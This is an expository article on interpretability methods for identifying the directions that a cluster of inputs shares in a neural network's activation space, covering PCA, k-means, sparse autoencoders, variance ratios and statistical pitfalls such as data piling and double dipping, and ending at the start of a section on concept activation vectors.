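# Finding the directions that a cluster of inputs shares in a neural network's activation space

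## Activations, directions and clusters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list at a given layer is the input's activation there. Inputs with something in common, such as film reviews, often have activations that lie close together. Researchers who try to explain trained networks want to know what the activations in such a group share. They usually look for feature directions, which are directions in the space of possible activations along which position varies with some property of the input. But "the directions in which a group lies" can mean at least three things, and a method that finds one may miss the others.

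### Inputs as points

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write a layer as a function $f$ that maps a text $x$ to a list of $d$ numbers, so $f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$. Language models compute one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word), and many image models compute one for each patch of the picture. Anyone who wants a single activation per review therefore has to choose, for instance by taking the last token's. A list of two numbers is a point on a map, and a list of three is a point in a room. The same formulas apply to lists of several thousand numbers. Activation space is the space of all possible lists at one layer, with one dimension per number.

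A toy layer with three numbers is enough to show the geometry. Suppose the first number represents how much a text is about films, the second represents the film's genre, and the third represents how formal the prose is.

| Text | Films | Genre | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a slapstick comedy | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Review of a romantic comedy | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Review of a thriller | 5 | 1 | 0 |
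| Review of a horror film | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Court ruling | −3 | 0 | 4 |

In real networks, a property usually corresponds to a direction that combines many of the activation's numbers, each with its own weight. A unit vector $v$ (a list of $d$ weights whose squares sum to 1) specifies a direction, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the position of an activation $h$ along it.

Distance between two activations is the ordinary straight-line kind:

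$$\|h - h'\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (h_i - h'_i)^2}$$

The activations of the slapstick and horror reviews are 4 apart, while those of the thriller review and the court ruling are 9 apart. A cluster is a group of activations that are closer to one another than background activations are. The background is the set of activations from a broad sample of inputs. A cluster's centroid is the mean of its activations, which for the four reviews is the point (5, 0, 0).

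Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two activations point from the origin, and ignores how far out they lie:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For the slapstick and horror reviews, it is 21/29, or about 0.72. Subtracting the centroid from both gives (0, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a cosine of −1, although the distance between them is still 4. High cosines within a group may therefore reflect little more than the whole group's distance from the origin.

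Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out the assumptions behind each measure. Rotating or shifting the space preserves distances. Rotating or uniformly rescaling it preserves cosines, but shifting it changes them unless the analyst centres the activations first. Stretching one axis more than another changes both distances and cosines. This matters most inside a transformer's attention mechanism, where one can stretch the "query" vectors and compensate in the "key" vectors without changing the model's output. Distances and cosines there therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of parameters. This stretching doesn't affect the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to.

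### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties of the input correspond to directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the intuition is older. In word vectors from 2013, the step from "man" to "woman" came out close to the step from "king" to "queen". Garg and colleagues put the hypothesis as a sum:

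$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is the amount of that property in the text. For any one text nearly all the amounts are zero, because most of the properties a model can distinguish are irrelevant to, say, a film review. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that the amounts are never negative, and gives a reason to think the directions are more than a convenient description. If the inputs cover enough combinations of properties, any equally economical set of directions is either the same set or needs at least twice as many directions at once for some input.

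Garg and colleagues also distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. Linear representation is the sum above, while linear accessibility means that a dot product with some reading direction $b_i$ recovers a property, $b_i \cdot f(x) \approx z_i(x)$. A property's reading direction need not match its representation direction. In their example with the properties "cat" and "happy", the two representation directions are not perpendicular to each other, but each reading direction is perpendicular to the other property's representation direction, and both readings are exact.

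A layer can hold more properties than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ properties are active at once, $d$ of the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store $m$ properties and read them linearly, so the number of properties can grow exponentially with $d$. Each reading also picks up a little of the other active properties, which is called interference. Reviews that are all equally "about films" will therefore tend to give slightly different readings, so in practice inputs agree only approximately along a direction.

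The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, has counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions and loses its order in one. They still treat activations as sparse sums, but let each term lie in a low-dimensional subspace instead of on a line. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can be blamed on the choice of feature. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and then test whether a linear readout recovers the feature to within a stated error. This narrower claim is much better because a failed test would count against it.

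### Concepts as regions

Another tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, starts from regions of the space. Gärdenfors models a concept as a convex region, which means that any point between two instances of the concept is also an instance, as *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies this idea to vision networks, with prototypes at focal, often extreme, points of each region. Here, a concept region is the part of activation space occupied by inputs that express the concept.

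*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops the assumption that a concept occupies a convex region. Its example is the concept of stripes in a classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four species sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras on one diagonal and lions and cows on the other, a straight line can separate any one species from the rest, which is all the classifier needs. No straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Convex regions can't separate them either, because a region containing both striped species and a region containing both plain species would overlap at the centre of the square. The network still keeps striped and plain animals apart, but the striped ones form two clusters, and a single "stripes direction" would not describe either cluster.

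The two views overlap more than their advocates' language suggests. A direction with a threshold also defines a region, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and Crabbé and van der Schaar treat it as a special case. The region view needs some restriction on shape, since otherwise any scatter of points would qualify. Crabbé and van der Schaar's restriction is that close neighbours in a densely populated part of the space should agree on whether the concept is present. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes each region by a centroid and a few directions of variation around it, fitted with a mixture of factor analyzers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) allows curved surfaces on which nearby points have similar meanings. If this is right, distance along the surface carries information that a list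 of separate directions doesn't show.

### Labelled groups and found clusters

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) sorts methods by where their concepts come from. In supervised methods, a person supplies the examples. They might tag a thousand texts as film reviews, often with a thousand other texts for contrast, and collect the activations for each text. The tagged texts may not lie close together, as the stripes example shows. In unsupervised methods, an algorithm searches the activations for clusters, and a person then tries to name them. These clusters are compact because the algorithm chose them for compactness, but their members may not share anything that a reader would recognise.

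The standard algorithm is k-means. The analyst picks a number of clusters $K$, and the procedure looks for the assignment and the centroids $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{h \in C_j} \|h - \mu_j\|^2$$

where $C_j$ is the set of activations in cluster $j$. It starts from rough centroids, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting points. It will also carve a featureless cloud into $K$ pieces if asked to, so the fact that k-means returned a cluster is weak evidence that the network has one.

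Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ and forms the covariance matrix, from which the variance along any unit vector $v$ follows directly:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top, \qquad \text{variance along } v = v^\top C v$$

The first principal component is the $v$ with the largest variance, the second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the four film reviews, the first component is the genre axis, with a variance of 2.5, and the other two axes have zero variance. Stretching an axis increases the variance along it, so PCA has the same dependence on scale that Yao and colleagues point out for distance.

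A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the linear representation hypothesis at its word and tries to recover the sum. Its encoder computes a list of $m$ weights from an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, usually many more than $d$ of them (many versions also add a constant vector to the rebuilt activation). Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

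$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

over a large sample. The penalty $R$ grows with the number of non-zero weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Because a plain count gives training no slope to follow, Engels and colleagues note, practitioners substitute a smoother penalty. Another sparsity rule simply caps the number of non-zero weights at some $k$. Either way each activation ends up with a short active set, the dictionary directions whose weight is not zero. One can see k-means as the extreme case, in which every activation gets exactly one entry from the dictionary, the centroid, at full weight.

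### What "the directions in which a group lies" can mean

The four film reviews share the film direction, because all four have the value 5 on it while texts in general vary widely. They also share the formality direction, where all four have the value 0 while other texts range from slang to statutes. The squared distance between two activations is the sum of their squared differences along perpendicular directions, so they can be close overall only if they have similar values along each one. The reviews form a compact cluster because they have similar values along these shared directions, where other texts differ.

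PCA on these reviews finds the genre direction. This is a direction of variation, meaning that the reviews differ from each other along it. It describes the shape of the cluster, which here is a short line from slapstick to horror. A real cluster may have several important directions of variation, and the few that account for most of the differences span its local subspace. The reviews would form a tighter cluster without their differences in genre, so the genre direction doesn't explain why they cluster.

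Another answer, from linear algebra, is that the reviews lie in the plane through the origin spanned by the film and genre axes. This is true but less informative than it sounds. The plane contains the point (−5, 0, 0), which is as far from films as a text can get. It also leaves out formality, although the reviews are close together partly because they are similarly formal. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane span it equally well, so we can't tell from the plane alone that the reviews have film in common and vary in genre.

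Allowing the flat surface to miss the origin solves part of the problem. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) defines an affine subspace as the set of points $Lq + b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset, the columns of $L$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and $q$ is any vector of coefficients. For the reviews, $b$ is the centroid (5, 0, 0) and the only column of $L$ is the genre direction, so the subspace no longer includes the point (−5, 0, 0). Now $b$ gives the cluster's location and $L$ gives the directions in which it varies, and the candidates for shared directions are all those perpendicular to the columns of $L$.

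A small change in procedure can switch an analyst from one meaning of "shared direction" to another unnoticed. PCA subtracts the mean, and on the reviews it ranks the genre axis first. Without subtracting the mean, the same computation ranks directions by average squared position, which is 25 for the film axis and 2.5 for the genre axis. The film axis then comes first because the group is far from the origin along it.

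Finding the directions a cluster shares requires comparing its variance with the background variance, because a direction that varies little within the cluster may vary little across all texts. For example, if a cluster of film reviews has ten strong directions of variation in a layer with 4,000 dimensions, 3,990 others remain. Along many of those, every text may have nearly the same value, including court rulings, so they don't distinguish film reviews from other texts. The variance ratio makes the comparison by dividing the variance within the cluster by the background variance along the same direction.

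## The mathematics of a compact cluster

A short identity connects the closeness of pairs of activations to the variance ratio of a direction. It gives each direction's exact contribution to the distances within a cluster.

### From distances to variances

Take a cluster of $n$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with centroid $\mu$, and write $a_i = h_i - \mu$ for each member's offset from the centroid. The squared distance between two members is

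$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 = \|a_i\|^2 + \|a_j\|^2 - 2\, a_i \cdot a_j$$

Now sum this over all $n^2$ ordered pairs. Each of the first two terms adds up to $n \sum_i \|a_i\|^2$. The last adds up to $-2\,\|\sum_i a_i\|^2$, which is zero because offsets from a mean cancel out. This sum counts every pair twice, so halving it gives

$$\sum_{i<j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2 = n \sum_i \|a_i\|^2 = n^2\, \mathrm{tr}(C)$$

where $C$ is the cluster's covariance matrix and the trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance within the cluster. For any full set of perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the trace is also the sum of the variances along them:

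$$\sum_{i<j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2 = n^2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k^\top C\, v_k$$

So the contributions from the directions in the set add up exactly to the pairwise sum. This works only for squared distances. If two points differ by 3 along one axis and 4 along another, their squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, but their distance is 5, not 3 + 4. The identity also applies to k-means, which tries to reduce the total, over all clusters, of the pairwise sum divided by $n$.

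For example, take four activations in a three-dimensional layer: (3.1, 1, 0.1), (3.1, −1, −0.1), (2.9, 1, −0.1) and (2.9, −1, 0.1). Across the background, the three coordinates are uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 4, 1 and 0.01.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance within the cluster | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the pairwise sum | 0.16 | 16 | 0.16 |
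| Background variance | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance ratio | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 |

The pairwise sum is 16 × 1.02 = 16.32, and nearly all of it comes from axis 2. PCA on the cluster also ranks axis 2 first, because the cluster varies most along it. Axes 1 and 3 tie for the smallest variance, but on axis 3 the members are no more alike than any other inputs. Of these procedures, only the variance ratio singles out axis 1, where the cluster's variance is 1/400 of the background variance.

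One could also subtract the cluster's variance from the background variance. Two random background activations have an expected squared distance of twice the total variance, which is 10.02. For two random draws from the cluster (allowing the same member twice), it is 2.04. The whole reduction of 7.98 comes from axis 1, so the difference and the ratio agree here, but they can disagree. An axis with a background variance of 0.04 and a within-cluster variance of 0.0001 would also have a ratio of 0.0025, but it would reduce the expected squared distance by only 0.08. The difference measures how much a direction contributes to the cluster's compactness, and the ratio measures how unusual the members' agreement along it is, so it is worth reporting both.

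### Finding the direction with the smallest ratio

In a real layer the activation's numbers are correlated, and the best direction is rarely one of the axes. With $B$ for the background covariance matrix, the variance ratio along $v$ is

$$r(v) = \frac{v^\top C\, v}{v^\top B\, v}$$

At the minimum, the gradient of $r$ with respect to $v$ is zero, which works out to

$$C v = r\, B v$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. If $B$ is invertible, the problem has $d$ solutions, each a direction with its own ratio $r$. The cluster shares the direction with the smallest $r$ most strongly. An equivalent method is to "whiten" the space first. The analyst multiplies every activation by $B^{-1/2}$, which gives the background a variance of 1 in every direction, then runs PCA on the cluster and takes the last component instead of the first.

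Stretching or mixing the axes changes neither the ratios nor their order, as long as the same invertible transformation applies to the cluster and the background. The ratio therefore avoids the dependence on scale that Yao and colleagues point out for distances. However, the solutions are perpendicular only in the whitened space. In the original space they are uncorrelated across the background but may lie at oblique angles, so the distance contributions above no longer add up over them.

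In Garg and colleagues' terms, the solution $v$ is a reading direction. As the reading rises, background activations tend to move in the direction $Bv$, which can be quite different from $v$.

Statisticians have mostly used this comparison for the opposite purpose, to find directions along which a group varies more than its background. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) maximises $v^\top (C - \alpha B)\, v$, where $\alpha$ sets how heavily the background counts. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary PCA on the group. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (Hawke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual demonstration, in which handwritten 0s and 1s are laid over photographs of grass, and plain grass is the background. In ordinary PCA the texture of the grass obscures the digits, and the contrast removes it. The shared directions are the eigenvectors of $C - \alpha B$ with the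 lowest eigenvalues, rather than the highest. In the worked example with $\alpha = 1$, the three axes score −3.99, 0 and 0.

Hawke and colleagues review three later objectives that don't require choosing $\alpha$ by hand. For a single direction, they reduce to $r$, $r - 1$ and $(r-1)/(r+1)$. All three increase with $r$, so they rank single directions identically, and the choice between them matters only when fitting several directions at once.

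Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for telling labelled groups apart, also maximises a ratio: the variance between the groups' centroids divided by the variance within the groups. Suppose the background consists entirely of labelled clusters that all have the same covariance $C$. Then $B = C + M$, where $M$ is the covariance of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, and

$$\frac{v^\top C\, v}{v^\top B\, v} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{v^\top M\, v}{v^\top C\, v}}$$

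The fraction at the bottom right is LDA's ratio, so maximizing it minimizes the variance ratio. The two methods can give different results when clusters have different shapes, because LDA pools the variance within all groups, whereas the variance ratio uses only the variance within the one cluster. They also treat the mean differently. If the four members in the example were centred on 0 along axis 1 instead of 3, their variance ratio there would still be 0.0025, but an LDA of the cluster against the background would give axis 1 a score of zero because the two means would coincide. The same would happen along a formality axis for a group of moderately formal texts whose shared level of formality is also the background average.

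### Cosine similarity

The average cosine similarity within a cluster splits over perpendicular directions as well. Scale each activation to unit length, $u_i = h_i / \|h_i\|$, so that the cosine of two activations is $u_i \cdot u_j$. With $\bar{u}$ for the mean of the scaled activations, the average over all ordered pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot u_j = \|\bar{u}\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (\bar{u} \cdot v_k)^2$$

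In the worked example, this average is 0.899, and all of it comes from axis 1 because the members' positions on the other two axes cancel out. The average includes each member's cosine of 1 with itself. Over the six pairs of different members, the average is 0.865. Axis 1 contributes 0.899 to that figure, axis 2 contributes −0.033, and axis 3 contributes almost nothing.

A direction matters for cosine similarity when the cluster's average position along it is far from the origin. Distance depends only on the spread around that average. Both measures lead to axis 1 here, but for different reasons. If the cluster were centred on 0 along axis 1, that axis would contribute nothing to the average cosine. An analyst who prefers cosines can still use the variance ratio by first scaling all activations, in both the cluster and the background, to unit length. The squared distance between two unit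 vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the analysis of squared distances then applies.

### Dictionary directions that overlap

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the weights of two activations differ by $\delta_a$ on each dictionary direction $d_a$. The squared distance between the rebuilt activations is

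$$\|\hat{h} - \hat{h}'\|^2 = \sum_a \delta_a^2\, \|d_a\|^2 + \sum_{a \neq b} \delta_a \delta_b\, (d_a \cdot d_b)$$

The second sum consists of cross terms, which belong to pairs of directions rather than single ones. Take two unit-length directions with an inner product of 0.8, and two activations whose weights differ by 1 on one direction and −1 on the other. The separate terms add up to 2 and the cross terms to −1.6, so the squared distance is 0.4. Deleting either feature raises the squared distance to 1.

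There is no single correct way to divide the cross terms. Splitting them equally gives each feature 0.2, which at least adds up to 0.4. Crediting each feature with the change caused by removing it gives −0.6 each. Measuring distance between the lists of weights avoids the problem, because each feature then has its own perpendicular axis. But that squared distance is 2 in this example, five times the value in activation space, which is where the rest of the network operates.

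Over a whole cluster, the pairwise sum becomes

$$n^2 \sum_{a,b} (d_a \cdot d_b)\, \mathrm{Cov}(z_a, z_b)$$

where the covariances are those of the weights within the cluster. Here there is some good news for anyone looking for shared features. A feature with the same weight in every member has zero covariance with everything, so it drops out, cross terms included. The difficulty comes from features whose weights vary together. It returns in full when one computes the background variance, because there the shared features vary too. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild adds further cross terms of its own.

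Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a different reason for not splitting distances by feature. They prove that any distance that is symmetric and linear in its arguments must be zero everywhere, and they measure a feature's importance by zeroing it and recording the change in distance. The proof is correct, but a distance can be split without being linear. Squared distance isn't linear in the activations, yet it splits exactly over perpendicular directions. The split fails when directions overlap. For cosines, it also fails because every feature affects the lengths in the denominator.

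### Why a point belongs to this cluster and not that one

For an activation $h$ that k-means has put in cluster $c$, compare the squared distances to a rival centroid $\mu_k$ and to its own centroid $\mu_c$:

$$\|h - \mu_k\|^2 - \|h - \mu_c\|^2 = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k) \cdot h + \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2$$

The $\|h\|^2$ terms cancel, so $h$ enters only through its position along the line between the two centroids. Suppose the worked cluster, centred on (3, 0, 0), has a rival centred on (3, 6, 0). The centroids differ only along axis 2, so axis 1 doesn't affect which cluster a point joins, even though it makes the cluster compact. Similarly, if the cluster holds reviews of comedies and the rival holds reviews of horror films, genre explains which cluster a review joins, while being about films explains why either group is tight compared with texts in general. If the rival were instead centred on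 (−3, 0, 0), only axis 1 would determine which cluster a point joins.

*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) rewrites a trained k-means model as a small neural network that gives the same assignments. The first layer computes the expression above for each other cluster $k$, with weights $2(\mu_c - \mu_k)$, and the second takes a soft minimum over the results. The output is large only if the point is much closer to its own centroid than to every other centroid. To explain an assignment, the method passes this output backwards through the network. Most of it goes to the unit for the nearest other cluster, and each input variable gets a share in proportion to its value times its weight. If the clustering was done on a deep network's activations, the same procedure continues back through that network's layers to the pixels.

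On handwritten digits, with one cluster fixed for each digit, the method explained why an image was in the "3" cluster mainly by two areas on its left side that would turn the 3 into an 8 if filled in. This explanation depends on the contrast with the neighbouring 8s and would change if they were absent. The method also isolates the evidence against each competing cluster. It beat two simple gradient methods in a test that replaced the supposedly most important pixels first and tracked how fast the evidence for the cluster fell. Two slower methods did better still, but they had an unfair advantage because the test took its replacement pixels from the same reference images that they used.

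Kauffmann and colleagues also clustered the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier, into eight groups at several depths. In the middle layers the clusters corresponded to edges, colours and textures, while in the last layer they corresponded to objects, such as a streetcar or a group of traffic signs. They had to scale the activations to unit length first, because their lengths varied so much that the clusters were otherwise degenerate.

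The shares depend on the choice of reference point. The squared distances from the member (3.1, 1, 0.1) to its own centroid and to the rival centroid at (3, 6, 0) differ by 24. With the origin as the reference, the simplest version of the rule splits this difference into −12 for axis 2 and 36 for the constant term, so the only axis that matters appears to count against membership. With the midpoint between the two centroids as the reference, the rule assigns the full 24 to axis 2.

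### Directions common to nearly all inputs

Suppose every input, in the cluster or outside it, had a fourth number equal to 10. The distances between inputs would not change, but the cosine between the background points (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) would rise from −1 to 0.92. Within the worked cluster, the fourth axis would supply about 92% of the average cosine, even though it does not distinguish the cluster from other inputs.

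A single coordinate can contribute almost all of the cosine similarity between a language model's activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four early transformers. In one layer of XLNet, the average cosine between unrelated tokens was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

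These coordinates also varied enough to determine which tokens looked similar, whereas a large constant would only have pushed all the cosines up together. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed just one of them from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained under 3% of the variation in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated the cosines weren't the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions, so the cosines reflected little of what the models used. These are old models, but Quemy's 2026 paper on token embeddings, discussed below, cites recent evidence that text embeddings from current models still collapse toward an average token.

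*All Bark and No Bite* remedies this by standardising each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. Standardising treats coordinates one at a time, so it can miss a dominant direction that mixes many of them. Whitening also corrects for such directions, and the variance ratio has whitening built in. A direction along which all inputs have similar values gets a ratio near 1, like axis 3 in the example.

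Whether a cosine is high enough to be meaningful also depends on the width of the layer. Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and about 0.016 for 4,096. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares models' average cosines with those of Gaussian data that has no preferred direction, and finds the models' averages far outside the range that such data produces. Random directions are therefore too lenient a baseline for a real model, and the average cosine between unrelated inputs at the same layer is a better one.

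Distance has a corresponding weakness when vectors differ in length. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied the tables of vectors that language models assign to tokens at the input. In high dimensions, two vectors of length $\rho$ in unrelated directions lie about $1.4\rho$ apart, but a very short vector lies only about $\rho$ from both. A few short vectors therefore become the nearest neighbours of thousands of unrelated tokens. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors cut one neighbour-based estimate of the table's dimension by 41–90% in eight of eleven models.

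A cluster of such short vectors would have a low variance ratio in every direction, so an analyst who sees that pattern should check the vectors' lengths before looking for a common meaning. Scaling the vectors to unit length usually solves this problem, but it can create another. In GLM-4.7, 485 near-zero vectors share a direction, so scaling collapses them onto a single point.

### Too few members

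After centring, fifty activations in a layer with 4,096 dimensions span at most 49 dimensions, so their sample variance is exactly zero along at least 4,047 mutually perpendicular directions. This is true of any fifty inputs, including texts picked at random. If the background varies in all directions, the smallest ratio of cluster variance to background variance is zero, and every direction in the space spanned by those perpendicular directions has that ratio.

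Statisticians call the effect data piling because the members pile up on a single point when projected onto such a direction. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that, with enough dimensions, some directions send each of two labelled classes to its own point. The denominator of LDA's ratio is then zero, so the ratio no longer picks out a best direction. One could choose the direction that puts the two points furthest apart, but the classes might still overlap heavily on new data.

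Even with more inputs than dimensions, a search through thousands of directions for the smallest variance will find some that are low by chance. Suppose we draw 16,384 random inputs, four times the number of dimensions, from a Gaussian background with variance 1 in every direction. According to random matrix theory, their smallest sample variance will be about $(1 - \sqrt{1/4})^2 = 0.25$. A ratio of 0.25 can therefore occur even when thousands of inputs share nothing.

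Large sample variances are biased upward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, simulate 50 observations in 1,000 dimensions, with true variances of 100 along ten directions and 1 along the rest. The limit formula they quote gives about 120 for each of the ten large sample variances, and at least 950 of the others are zero.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a simpler matrix. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) replaces the covariance in the denominator of its ratio with $(1-\beta) I + \beta C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance $(1-\beta)/\beta$ to the data. The method looks for directions where another group varies more, so to find shared directions one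 inverts the ratio and applies the formula to the cluster. With $\beta = 0.9$, the noise variance is 0.11, and the worked example's ratios change from 0.0025, 1 and 1 to about 0.03, 1.1 and 12. Axis 1 still has by far the lowest ratio. A direction now scores well only if the background variance along it is large compared with the added noise, which gives a sensible way to rank the thousands of directions that had tied at zero.

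The choice of the simpler matrix matters. Shrinking toward the background covariance $B$ changes every ratio from $r$ to $(1-\beta) + \beta r$, so all the ties remain. More shrinkage is also not always better. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) discusses settings with very many dimensions and few samples where the best discriminant uses negative shrinkage, after projection onto a suitable subspace. In these settings, independent test data pile up as well.

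A more direct check is to find the direction using some of the group's members and compute its variance ratio on the held-out rest. For fifty random texts, the ratio would be zero on the texts used for the search and around 1 on new ones. For a real shared direction, it should stay low on the held-out members too. A category vector estimated from a few dozen words needs the same check because its samples are similarly scarce.

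### Clusters that an algorithm chose for their tightness

Held-out members are a fair test only if something other than their activations determines which inputs belong to the cluster. In labelled groups, the label determines membership. K-means assigns inputs by the position of their activations, so the members agree along certain directions partly because the algorithm excluded inputs that didn't.

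Huang and colleagues give an exact result for the simplest case. Take a single Gaussian cloud with no clusters in it, and cut it in two so as to make the halves as compact as possible. The variance left within the halves, as a fraction of the total, is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest of the variances $\lambda_i$ along the cloud's principal components. The cut runs across the direction of greatest variance, and within each half the variance along that direction falls to $1 - 2/\pi$, or 36%, of what it was. The other directions don't change. If the background in the worked example were Gaussian, cutting it in two would produce two "clusters" with variance ratios of 0.36, 1 and 1. Axis 1 would look like a shared direction of both.

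More clusters make this worse. When one direction dominates the variance, k-means divides the cloud into slices along it, and the average ratio falls to about 0.12 with four slices and 0.0025 with 32. The ratio in the worked example is also 0.0025. That would be strong evidence for a group that someone labelled in advance, but it could be no evidence at all for one of the many clusters that k-means returned.

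Biologists who sort cells into clusters and then test which genes differ between them have the same problem. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls it "double dipping", because the same data are used to form the hypothesis and to test it. In simulations of single-cell data, *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) finds that double dipping produces too many false differences when the real ones are weak. Splitting the data once also fails when the real differences are even weaker.

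Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, show why splitting the data between clustering and testing can fail. They drew 100 points at a time from a two-dimensional cloud with no real clusters, divided them into three clusters with k-means and tested whether the centroids differed. Over 2,000 repetitions, the ordinary test gave far too many small p-values. They then clustered one part of the data and tested on the other. The test was still badly wrong, because they had to assign the new points to clusters by position, which separated those points just as k-means had separated the first part.

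The test compares the observed gap between two centroids only with gaps that would have led k-means to the same clusters. In one example, the centroids were 4.37 apart, and pushing them closer than 3.59 changed the clustering, so the test measures how surprising 4.37 is among gaps above 3.59. It works for k-means with any number of clusters. However, it assumes Gaussian noise of a known size, equal in all directions, and a model's activations are far from meeting that assumption.

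Random data matched to the real data are a more practical control. SigClust, the procedure that Huang and colleagues improve, measures how compact a two-way split of the data is. It then estimates the variances along the principal components, generates many Gaussian data sets with those variances, and splits each of them in the same way. The real split is significant only if it is more compact than nearly all the random ones. To adapt this to shared directions, an analyst would generate random activations with the background's mean and covariance, run the same clustering with the same number of clusters and shrinkage, and record the smallest variance ratio in each random cluster. A real cluster's ratio has to be lower than these.

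A cluster should also be compared with random clusters of similar size. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that standard SigClust can't validate a split between a few outliers and everything else. Splits in activation space are often this unbalanced, since a topic such as film reviews may make up a thousandth of the inputs.

Even then, beating the control shows only that the activations aren't a single Gaussian cloud. SigClust defines a cluster as a sample from one Gaussian, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that by this definition even uniformly distributed data may not count as one cluster. If activations are sums of a few properties out of many, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, then they aren't Gaussian, so some clusters could pass the test without corresponding to anything the network treats as a group.

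## Groups of inputs known to share a concept

In labelled groups, a person decides which inputs belong, which avoids the selection effect that makes k-means clusters look tight. The analyst then looks for what distinguishes the activations of those inputs from the activations of other inputs. Researchers have disagreed about what form this difference takes. Early work fitted a single direction, and later work allowed a region with several parts. Recent studies of language models describe categories by vectors of definite length or by lists of attributes.

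### One direction per concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To find one for stripes in an image classifier, they gathered pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and took the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

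They then measured whether the network's output depends on that direction. For a zebra picture with activation $h$, the sensitivity is

$$S = \nabla \ell_{\text{zebra}}(h) \cdot v$$

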